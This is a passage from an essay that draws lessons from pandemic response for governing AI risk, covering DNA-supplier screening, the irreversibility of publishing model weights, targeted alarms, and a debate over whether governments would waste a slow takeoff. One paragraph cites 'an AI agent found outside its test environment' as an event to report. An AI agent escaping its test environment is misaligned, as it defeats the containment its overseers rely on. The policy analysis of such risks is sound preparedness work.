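Funders can stop a dangerous experiment, just as a company can stop a model, and health officials can use their ordinary tools if that fails. Ord wanted heavy investment in methods such as nanopore sequencing, which reads genetic material directly and might reveal a new pathogen much earlier. He noted that these methods would also help against engineered pathogens. His proposal has become more persuasive since the Ebola epidemic of 2026, when a standard test missed a rare but natural virus. Someone designing a biological weapon could try to make it evade such tests.

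Nobody can recall a published genetic sequence or a model's published weights. But a sequence is harmless until somebody turns it into a physical organism, so DNA suppliers have a chance to refuse to make the DNA. A person with a copy of a model needs only suitable computers, which have many other uses, so a supplier who screened computer sales would learn much less about a buyer's intentions than a DNA supplier does.

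### Lessons to keep, change and drop

The lessons that carry over best concern how people organise a response, because these do not depend on what causes the harm. Officials should settle who will decide, and on what finding, before they are under pressure. People should report an unexplained event without waiting to identify its cause, whether the event is a cluster of deaths or an AI agent found outside its test environment. Warnings should go to someone who is required to act on them. Governments that did little in February 2020 and an agency that checked its public inbox once a day had very different problems, but neither responded promptly to a warning that had been published or delivered.

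Other lessons need changing before they apply to AI. Early action against an outbreak comes soon after the first cases, but the best time to act on AI is before an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights. A single international alarm works for disease because most countries need to take similar precautions. An AI alarm would have to reach different people for different threats: hospitals and banks for a cyberattack, DNA suppliers for a biological plot, and rival developers for a fault that their own models might share. Governments would also need several defences against AI threats, while public health can often use one against a disease.

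Of the lessons from pandemics, learning from small disasters needs the most care when applied to AI. South Korea prepared well for COVID-19 after an outbreak of another coronavirus, but the UK's preparations for flu were of limited use against COVID-19. Similarly, companies that repair the faults behind the breaches of 2026 may become better at preventing break-ins but no better at preventing biological misuse. Investigators should therefore ask what else the same weakness could have allowed, as well as how to prevent a repeat of the accident.

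A few pandemic lessons do not carry over to AI. Epidemiologists can use an infection's doubling time to estimate how much harm a week's delay will cause, but nobody has measured a comparable rate of harm for AI. The swine flu virus of 1976 disappeared by itself, which made waiting look wise, but a dangerous model does not disappear once people have copies. If someone runs better tests, such as a larger trial with novices, they may show that a model thought to be dangerous never was.

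One pandemic is also too little evidence for Krakovna's broadest conclusion, that governments would probably waste a slow takeoff because they wasted the warnings of COVID-19. Shah noted that somebody could use the same event to argue that people might avert the worst effects of AI, since they reduced the deaths from COVID-19 to a fraction of what they might have been, but he did not accept that argument either. Taiwan and the United States received the same public warnings in January 2020 and responded very differently, so the pandemic is better evidence about which preparations help than about whether governments will make them.
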